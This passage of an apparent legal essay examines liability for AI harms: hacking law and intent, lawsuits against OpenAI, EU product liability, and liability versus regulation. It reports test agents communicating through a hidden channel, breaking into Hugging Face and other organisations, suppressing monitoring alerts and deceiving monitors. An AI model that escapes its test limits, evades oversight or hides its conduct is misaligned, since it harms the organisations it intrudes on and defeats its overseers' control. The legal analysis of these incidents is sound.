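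The timing in July supports the view of Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not bring a hacking charge because prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew at the time. According to OpenAI, the agents' last recorded activity inside Hugging Face came six days before the alert that led to its discovery. Bailey also has experience with the statute's excesses. Derek Johnson reports that Bailey helped write the policies that moved the department away from prosecuting well-meaning security researchers, who often do intend to enter the systems they test.

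That history suggests caution about loosening the intent requirement. But the requirement can also produce odd results. Mishcon de Reya warns that laws against hacking may not distinguish defensive from offensive access. A company that follows an attacking agent back into someone else's computer to stop it enters on purpose, so it may be easier to convict than the company that let the agent loose.

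### When does a company know?

Elimu Kajunju replied to Bailey that repeated incidents make later ones "knowing". That argument depends on when a company first knew, and the disclosures since July make that date less clear for OpenAI.

OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the company opened a security incident, removed some exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and then resumed testing. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. If that is right, the company had important pieces of the evidence, but the people who restarted the tests didn't have all of them.

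They may be negligent if they should have connected the facts, but that probably isn't enough for a crime that requires intent, because prosecutors would have to show that someone knew.

The more tests a developer runs, the harder it also becomes to claim that it did not know a break-in would happen. Suppose one run in 23,500 ends in a break-in, as in Anthropic's review, and that runs are independent of one another. A developer that makes 10,000 runs then has about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. With 141,000 runs, the chance is above 99%, and the developer could be practically certain that some agent will break into some computer. The rate is only illustrative, because four of the six runs that ended in break-ins affected the same organisation, so they were hardly independent, and Anthropic has presumably fixed the fault.

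Statistical certainty that a crime will occur probably doesn't meet Ryan Calo's strict standard, under which a company must be substantially certain of the crime and go ahead anyway, because courts seldom treat that kind of certainty as intention. The builder of a long tunnel may be almost sure that somebody will be hurt during ten years of work, but nobody concludes that he meant to injure the worker who breaks an arm. Kajunju's argument would be strongest against a developer who had watched a particular model attack a particular service and then repeated the test without changing anything.

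### Risky agents without intentions

If the trouble lies in looking for an intention, the law could use rules that don't require one. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs, at least those that existed at the time, don't have intentions as humans do. Rules that depend on intention could therefore give immunity to anyone who uses a program in place of a person. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the programs, and through them the people responsible, by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do.

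The law already has two ways of doing this. It can ascribe an intention, as the law of deliberate injuries does when it treats somebody who knows that his act is substantially certain to hurt another person as having intended the result. Or it can require reasonable care whatever anybody intended, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin would use both. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design, maintain and deploy the program would have to act reasonably, even where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

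People could then be held responsible in several ways. A company might be liable for what a program does on its behalf, as an employer is for an employee. It might also be liable for training or supervising the program carelessly, or for offering others a program that it should have known was dangerous. In each case a person or a company is liable, because Ayres and Balkin regard the dispute as one between groups of people, with the technology in between.

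Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on the reason the law requires intention. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats unless he had some awareness that others would find his words threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what counts as a threat. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They also hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one, an advantage that can be identified with Paul Ohm's substitution test.

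This is persuasive for compensation. If a clinic would have to pay for a receptionist's careless mistake, it should also have to pay when a program it installs instead makes the same mistake. It is much less persuasive for punishment, because the defendant would be an engineer or a company, and an intent requirement protects the defendant's liberty. Read literally, the proposal could turn an engineer's ordinary carelessness into the crime of hacking. Ayres and Balkin work out their idea for defamation and copyright, where the usual result is an order to pay, and they don't settle how it would apply to hacking.

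The claim that programs lack intentions is also harder to defend than it was in 2024, because at least one agent has since debated in writing whether to break into a company. But the proposal doesn't depend much on that claim. Even if agents have purposes of some kind, a court can still ask whether their developers took reasonable care. Gervais and Nay would also hold the developer liable, but on different legal grounds, and a victim might not notice the difference.

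An objective standard wouldn't by itself decide the July case. A court would hear about OpenAI's weakened safeguards, the warning signs in May and the alert that came only on 19 July. OpenAI could point out that it had tried to isolate the test, that the agents used a previously unknown flaw, and that laboratories need such tests to learn what their models can do. Ayres and Balkin compare careless AI design to defective product design, which courts often judge by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. A court could then find the test worthwhile and still find that OpenAI should have isolated it better.

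### Suing without proving intent

The hacking statute lets prosecutors bring charges and also lets victims sue, but only if they suffered loss from a violation. Proving a violation again raises the question of intention, which a negligence claim avoids.

A company in Hugging Face's position would have clear expenses to claim for, such as repairs and outside investigators. But it might struggle to recover them, because courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial harm, where nobody is injured and nothing is physically broken. A victim who doesn't know about an intrusion can't sue at all, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases would not have known about theirs if Anthropic had not gone back through its records.

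Hugging Face chose not to sue, so the suit filed on 29 September comes from an outsider, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). It uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a claim against a business practice for breaking another law, in this case the state's anti-hacking statute. LASST says that it was itself harmed because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

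The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The term fits if OpenAI's managers suspected what the agents were doing and chose not to look. OpenAI's own account, in which one team saw the signs and another didn't understand them, sounds more like carelessness. LASST also cites a California law, AB 316, that stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy, but removing that defence doesn't prove that the company knew what its AI was doing.

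The order that LASST wants would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access, so OpenAI could obey it fully and still have another accident. The group has also asked the court to forbid unfair business practices, and this broader request could do more to change how the company runs its tests. OpenAI says that it has taken a series of actions since the incident and that the suit is "completely without merit".

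### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went to the same court on 16 November with claims that depend even less on hacking law. In one, for public nuisance, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and so put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. For that claim, the state doesn't need to show that anyone meant to enter a computer, and a court can act against a continuing danger before it causes further damage.

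But the state will have to show that the danger extended to the public. Hugging Face is a private company, and the agents took little from it that belonged to its customers. The state probably included the other incidents to show this wider danger, especially the alleged entries into Australian government websites and dozens of other organisations. If the state wins, a judge may have to write safety rules for an AI laboratory's experiments. Crootof and Ard's question about institutions would suggest giving that job to somebody with more technical help.

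The other claim is that OpenAI misled its users and the public about its safety and testing. Boone quotes the complaint's allegation that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The state contrasts this with OpenAI's promises about safety and security, and points to OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. This may be the easier claim to prove, because a court can compare public statements with internal records. But it would fail against a laboratory that had made no such promises, even if the same test led to the same intrusion.

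Bonta wants a court order, the profits from the practices he calls risky, and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if a million people had each received a misleading promise and the court counted each promise separately.

In reply, OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published, to stronger safeguards, and to a new framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. It also complains that the state has singled it out, which may be fair, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems. A company accused of carelessness can cite common practice to show that its precautions were normal, but the more laboratories have seen the problem, the harder it is for any of them to argue that the next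 break-in was unforeseeable.

Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

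## Product liability: when an AI system is defective

A claim for strict product liability avoids the search for an intention altogether, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness either. She does have to establish four other things. With a kettle that catches fire they are usually straightforward, but each can be uncertain with an AI system:

- **A product.** A shop sells the kettle as an object. A chatbot usually runs on its maker's computers, so a court may call it a service, and strict liability generally doesn't apply to services.
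- **A defect.** An expert can compare a faulty kettle with others of the same model. An AI system may respond differently each time it gets the same request, and its maker can change it overnight.
- **Causation.** The expert may find a burnt wire in the kettle. When an agent goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model, the app around it, a connected tool or the user's own request.
- **Damage that the law compensates.** A fire injures people or destroys their belongings. An agent's mistake may only cost somebody money, and product liability generally excludes purely financial loss.

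The EU has revised its law with software in mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. (The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 brought the start forward by a day.)

### Software becomes a product

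The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity. Lawyers disagreed about whether that included software, especially software supplied without a disc. The new definition explicitly includes software. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the rules, this covers AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

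A company can be liable for a defective chatbot even if it gives the chatbot away, because the rules cover free products that are supplied commercially. Open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business is exempt. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Information is still not a product, so a reader can't use these rules against the publisher of an e-book with bad advice in it.

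### Behaviour that changes

Under the revised directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

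That helps when behaviour varies between runs. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 tasks. An expert who repeats the task 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01), and would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance. Failing to reproduce the fault is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. Courts will still have to decide what failure rate the public should accept. One mistake in 10,000 might be fine for software that recommends music but not for an agent that can delete files.

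The old directive let a producer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. This made sense for products like kettles, which manufacturers rarely alter after sale, but not for software that they continue to update. The revised directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a missing safety update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Releasing a better model doesn't by itself make the previous one defective, which matters because AI developers replace their models every few months.

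Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. An AI company might still use the defence for an obscure flaw in a particular model, but it would be much less convincing to argue that agents in general are unpredictable, since researchers have documented that for years.

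### Proving what went wrong

A claimant who can show her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

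In many AI cases, the defect will be less obvious than an exploding bottle. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the damage, she only has to show that it is likely. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so evidence that makes a defect 60% likely might be enough here even where it would fail under the usual standard. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and say that the claimant needn't explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

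She may not have to work out which company's software failed, either. If a defective model makes an app defective, the makers of both can be liable for the whole loss, and they can argue afterwards about how to share it.

### The deleted records

Suppose Rasa, a self-employed baker in Vilnius, uses an AI agent to organise her files. The agent first went on sale in mid-December 2026. In January its maker installs an update, and the next time Rasa asks the agent to tidy her files, it deletes three folders. One contains family photos, another her customers' orders, and the third an address book she uses for both friends and customers. She has no backup.

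| Rasa's loss | Amount | Likely award under the 1985 directive | Likely award under the revised directive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovering the photos | €400 | €0 | €400 |
| Restoring the address book | €300 | €0 | €0 |
| Restoring the orders | €2,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Income from cakes she couldn't deliver | €5,000 | €0 | €0 |

Under the old rules, the maker could have argued that an agent running on its own servers was a service. Even if the agent was a product, the defect came with the update, after the maker had put the agent on the market. Rasa would have had to prove the defect and its effect without the new presumptions. The old directive also covered property damage only if the property was for private use and the damage exceeded €500. A court might not have treated a digital photo as property, and €400 was below the threshold.

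Under the revised rules, the agent is a product and the update is within its maker's control. Deleting folders that nobody asked it to delete may well be an obvious malfunction, so the court could presume a defect. The maker might rebut that presumption by using logs to show that Rasa had told the agent to remove everything she hadn't opened for five years. If she could have restored the photos from a free backup, she would have had no financial loss to claim for.

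She recovers €400 of her €7,700. The directive covers the destruction of data only if the data isn't used professionally, so she can't claim for the orders, the income she lost because of them, or the address book, which she uses partly for work. If the agent had ruined a laptop that she uses for both work and family, she could have claimed for it, because the directive excludes property only when its use is exclusively professional. According to the recitals, the rule for data is stricter to avoid too many lawsuits. If Rasa's bakery were a company, it could claim nothing, because only human beings can claim under the directive for damage they suffer.

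She can still sue for the other losses under her contract or national negligence law. But the contract may limit what the maker has to pay, a limit that the directive forbids for claims under its own rules.

The result could also change if the agent had gone on sale in March 2026. The old rules would then normally apply, even though the harmful update came in January 2027. The new rules would apply if the update was a substantial modification, which counts as putting the product on the market again. Unless product safety law sets another test, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. An update that lets a read-only agent delete files would probably qualify. A small repair that goes wrong might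 not, so for some years two customers with the same complaint could have different rights.

### Has it become national law?

Rasa has the advantage of living in Lithuania, which has already written the directive into its national law. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

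A baker in Seville may therefore be worse off if Spain is late in adopting the directive. Until Spain adopts it, she generally can't enforce it against a private company, although Spanish judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. She might have a claim against the Spanish state for the delay.

Even the finished laws will differ. The directive lets states exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Finland does so. Finland and Sweden have also drafted easier tests for when a claimant's difficulties justify a presumption. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids states to adopt rules stricter or more lenient than its own.

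### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second law might have helped with claims like the rest of Rasa's. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. As Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains, courts could have ordered these companies to disclose technical documents. Courts could also have presumed causation once the claimant had proved the other parts of her case.

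The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. It said this was because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The proposal was already in trouble when the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris shortly before the announcement.

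The withdrawal mostly affects people whose losses fall outside product liability. Suppose a landlord carelessly sets up a screening program that works as designed, and it rejects a tenant because of somebody else's debts. The program may not be defective, and the revised directive doesn't compensate for discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial loss on their own. The tenant might have a claim under data protection or equality law. Otherwise she depends on her country's ordinary fault rules, and the landlord and the software company have most of the evidence.

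The proposal would have made her case easier to prove, but it created no new right to compensation, so she would still have needed a national rule that covered her loss. One of its recitals also excluded harm caused by a human decision if the AI system had only given advice. A landlord who glanced at the program's score before rejecting her might therefore have escaped liability. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have narrowed this exception where the score had largely determined his decision.

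### The Character.AI ruling

American product liability is mostly state law, and no federal statute settles whether software is a product. The question came up when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, Sewell, killed himself. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters, and Garcia alleged that Sewell had become attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. The company replied that its app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims.

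In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia alleged, among other defects, that the app did not check users' ages and had no way to report problems. The judge relied partly on a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver before he hit somebody, because that claim was about how the app worked, regardless of the ideas in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

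The ruling is well known but has limited legal authority. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties later settled, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested her reasoning.

The law professor Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the reasoning is wrong, because nothing intangible should count as a product and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. He has a point about Garcia's complaint that the characters imitated human mannerisms, since they did so mostly in words. But one can describe a defect such as a missing age check without quoting any conversation. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment prevents governments from requiring age checks online, so their absence can't be a defect. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic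 websites. The ruling doesn't decide the matter for chatbots, but Goldman's claim no longer holds for all websites.

The distinction would be easier to apply to Rasa's agent. It deleted her files without persuading her of anything, so its maker would struggle to describe the deletion as an expression of ideas.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. This is a design claim of the kind that survived in Garcia's case.

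OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The misuse argument would probably be weaker under the EU's revised rules, whose recitals count the predictable behaviour of children as foreseeable use.

The Raines' case is now part of a larger group. National Law Review reports that the court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing and that its "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. In August the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed in October. The court doesn't appear to have decided yet whether ChatGPT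 is a product.

OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued, in part, that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one". The company also argued that a chatbot isn't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime. Judge Conway's ruling doesn't bind the court in those suits.

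Plaintiffs can also win without establishing that software is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls the verdict a landmark but argues that California should treat such features as products, which would mean injured users no longer had to prove negligence.

### Florida's complaint

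Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI depends much less on the definition of a product. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices and on public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. It cites, for example, Altman's description of a model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court can compare such a claim with ChatGPT's performance whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

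Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, and alleges that he decided which features went into production.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The court does not seem to have ruled yet. In the shooting cases, which involve some of the same accusations, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

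*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed similar suits on 14 October. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states may win court orders and penalties, but an injured user may still need to bring her own claim to get compensation.

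### What AB 316 changes

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot would fail under that law.

The law doesn't make AI a product or impose strict liability. A claimant must still prove a defect or carelessness, as well as causation and a loss that the law compensates. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

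This leaves room for an argument close to the one that California banned. The maker of Rasa's agent could not argue in a Californian court that the agent acted alone, but in a negligence case it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion. Both arguments might rest on the same evidence. AB 316 therefore makes the most difference when the defendant has no other defence. The law also would not help Rasa recover her €5,000 in lost income through product liability, because American courts, too, generally exclude purely financial loss from such claims.

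### A new risk or a narrow definition?

Faulty programs deleted people's files long before AI agents existed. To see whether AI caused Rasa's legal difficulties, we can imagine that an ordinary file-management program, rather than the agent, wiped the same folders after an update. Under the 1985 directive she would face almost the same obstacles, because the program might not be a product, the defect would have arisen after its release, and the photos might not be property. The old definition of a product was too narrow for software in general, so the EU added software to it rather than writing a special rule for AI.

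AI does make the defect harder to prove, because an AI system may not repeat its mistake when given the same input, whereas an ordinary program usually will. But the new presumptions also apply to medicines and medical devices, whose complexity has long made it hard for claimants to prove what went wrong. Legislators considered business losses like Rasa's and decided to leave them out of the revised directive, so their exclusion is not a legal gap.

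Product liability is harder to apply when words cause the harm. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

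If a chatbot gave her the same advice, the revised directive could be read either way. The advice is information, which is not a product, but the chatbot is software, and according to the recitals software can cause damage by running. An editor can check a newspaper column before printing it, but nobody normally checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. The reader's injury would be familiar, but the legal question would be new, because nobody drafting the 1985 directive had reason to consider a product that writes its own advice.

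## When existing law is enough and when new rules are needed

A court can decide whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective only after someone has followed the advice and been harmed. People can tolerate that delay for a minor harm such as a rash, but they may prefer rules that apply beforehand when the harm could be an epidemic or a failed power grid. Legislators have to choose between liability, prior regulation and a mixture of the two.

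### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), argued that the choice depends on four conditions:

1. Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands its business better than officials do.
2. Whether the company could pay for the harm. If it couldn't, the threat of having to pay loses some of its force.
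3. Whether the company might escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each lose too little to sue.
4. What each system costs to run. Courts have work only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

He thought that existing practice broadly followed these conditions. Governments mostly leave ordinary accidents to lawsuits, but they directly regulate many serious dangers to health and the environment.

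For AI, some of the conditions favour liability and others favour prior regulation. Developers know their models better than any official does, which favours liability. But victims may not notice an intrusion, which favours prior regulation. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice. The cost of inspection depends on whom the government inspects. If inspecting one company costs $1 million a year, inspecting ten developers of advanced models costs $10 million, while inspecting 50,000 businesses that use those models costs $50 billion. It could therefore make sense to inspect the developers and rely on liability for most of the businesses.

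None of the four conditions depends on whether the risk is new. Oil spills are an old risk, but a spill can cost more than the shipping company owns, so governments inspect tankers and require insurance. Liability should work well when an AI agent orders forty dozen eggs instead of four, a fairly new way to lose money, because the customer notices at once, knows whom to blame and can expect the agent's supplier to be able to pay.

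Novelty can still matter indirectly, because it affects what people know. If no accident has happened yet, the company and the regulator are both guessing. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains why this gives liability an advantage. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm that occurred, while a regulator has to estimate the harm in advance and decide which precautions are worth their cost. But this advantage matters little if the first accident causes more harm than anyone can pay for.

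### A company that can't pay

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The company owns $1 billion, and a precaution costing $50 million would remove the risk entirely. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the precaution is worth to society twice its price. But the company can't lose more than it owns. Its expected liability is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it won't spend $50 million on the precaution.

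Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause may take too little care, and may also take up activities they should have left alone. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a judgment of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

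Let *p* be the probability of the accident, *H* the harm, *A* the company's assets and *c* the cost of a precaution that removes the risk. A company that cares only about money buys the precaution if

*p* × (the smaller of *A* and *H*) > *c*

For the same 1% risk of $10 billion in harm, companies of different sizes would decide as follows:

| Company | Assets | Most it could pay | Expected liability | Buys the $50 million precaution? |
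|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Small deployer | $2 million | $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| Company in the example | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| Larger company | $6 billion | $6 billion | $60 million | Yes |
| Very rich developer | $500 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The turning point is $5 billion, so a company may have enough reason to be careful even if it could pay for only half the harm.

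The very rich developer buys the precaution only if it expects victims to sue and win. If they have a 40% chance of tracing the harm and proving their case, its expected liability falls to $40 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Even this developer could pay only a tenth of a $5 trillion harm, which would put it in the same position as the company with $1 billion.

The small deployer couldn't afford the $50 million precaution, and it wouldn't buy a $25,000 one either. A legislature could respond by making the developer liable for what its customers do with the system. Shavell notes that a richer party often has some control over the party that causes the harm, and may be able to withhold money or a service from it. A developer could, for instance, refuse to supply a clinic that had no doctor checking the system's advice. But this would lead to more lawsuits, and developers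 would have to spend money investigating their customers.

The problem is milder under negligence law. Suppose another precaution costs $6 million and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the company with $1 billion would not take it, because the $6 million cost and the remaining $5 million in expected liability total $11 million, more than the $10 million it faces if it does nothing. Under negligence law, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. The company would therefore spend $6 million to avoid the whole $10 million, but only if a court would know that the precaution exists and regard it as reasonable care.

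Another possible remedy is to require insurance by law. A fair premium for the full $10 billion would be $100 million, but $90 million of that would cover losses the company could never have paid, so it has little reason to insure voluntarily. If insurers could check for the $50 million precaution, they would charge almost nothing to companies that had it, and companies would buy the precaution. Otherwise, insurers would charge everyone the same, and a fully insured company would have even less reason to be careful. Some precautions, such as installing a firewall, are easier to check than others, such as having night staff read the alerts.

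Shavell also considers a tax equal to the expected harm. The company can afford $100 million, though not $10 billion, and would buy the precaution to avoid the tax. But the government would need a good estimate of the risk. If it put the probability at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would set the tax at $10 million, and the company would pay the tax instead of buying the precaution. The tax is less reliable for a new risk because there are no past accidents from which to estimate its probability.

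Finally, the government could order the company to take the precaution. But it has to know that the precaution exists, and it may overlook a better one. Such rules also tend to govern how carefully a company acts rather than how often. For example, a rule might require an isolated environment for every test of a hacking model without limiting the number of tests, even though each test adds some risk. Since liability and regulation both have weaknesses, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using them together is generally best. Regulators can require the precautions they know about, and the threat of a lawsuit can encourage companies to take others.

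### Enforcing, explaining and amending the law

Governments can respond to an AI risk with measures that range, roughly from weakest to strongest, from enforcing existing law to issuing guidance, amending one requirement, banning a narrow practice, requiring tests and reports, and creating a regulator that can block a model. A stronger response is not always better. For example, a regulator that approves models won't find a scammer who clones a grandson's voice.

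Enforcement is the right response when a rule plainly covers the conduct but nobody has applied it. The FTC needed no AI statute to act against DoNotPay's "robot lawyer", because misleading advertising was already unlawful. Guidance helps when a duty applies but companies can't tell how to meet it, as with the ICO's planned code on AI and automated decisions. Guidance is quick to write and easy to revise, but it can't change the words of the law.

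A law needs amending when one of its requirements excludes cases the law was meant to cover. For example, the EU's old definition of a product arguably excluded software. The intent requirement in hacking law is harder to change because it also protects people who access a computer by accident.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that the general rules of the common law, which judges develop case by case, can deal with most new technology, and that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". His best example is defamation, where the law has never required the defendant to have written the false statement. A Georgia case held a telephone company liable for printing a repair shop's slogan in its directory as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Courts mainly ask whether the defendant published the statement and was at fault, and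 they can ask the same about a chatbot's maker, even though no person wrote the chatbot's words.

Dickinson also shows that judges have ways to deal with opaque machines. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a court let claims proceed although the plaintiffs' expert couldn't say with certainty which software bug was responsible. Courts could also adopt strict liability for physical injuries, or follow a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, to call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the average across people and AI systems doing the same task.

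Dickinson supports his warning about special laws with the history of the lift. Courts first applied the ordinary duty of care, but legislatures soon added detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that went faster than 200 feet per minute, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look silly now, but his notes also mention statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible. A later judgment that a door would have been reasonable does little for someone who has already fallen down an open shaft.

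Judges also need cases to set precedents. Hugging Face didn't sue, and the parties to the Character.AI case settled, so neither dispute gave later victims a firm one. Where nobody can prove fault, Dickinson suggests that victims rely on their own insurance. Insurance may pay for a wrecked car, but it gives the developer no reason to prevent the next crash. His approach is convincing for harms that victims notice and companies can pay for, such as a false accusation by a chatbot, but it offers much less protection against the 1% chance of $10 billion in harm.

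### Banning one practice

A "nudification" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An EU ban on such apps took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

Fake sexual images are an amplified risk, but the EU still had good reason to choose a new rule. A law against sharing the images may not apply to the company that sells the tool for making them. Banning the tool closes that gap and does little harm, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for software that makes nude images of strangers. The FTC's order against Rytr, which the agency later set aside, was harder to defend because honest customers might also want help writing reviews.

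The ban can't remove image models that people have already saved, but it can make the apps harder to sell and advertise.

Bans become riskier as their definitions get broader. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in a headline that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". A court can recognise a nudification app much more easily than a precursor to superintelligence, whatever the merits of stopping superintelligence.

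### Requiring tests and reports

Sometimes the main problem is that nobody outside a company knows what its systems can do or what has gone wrong. Rules that require the company to test its systems and report test results and incidents address that problem.

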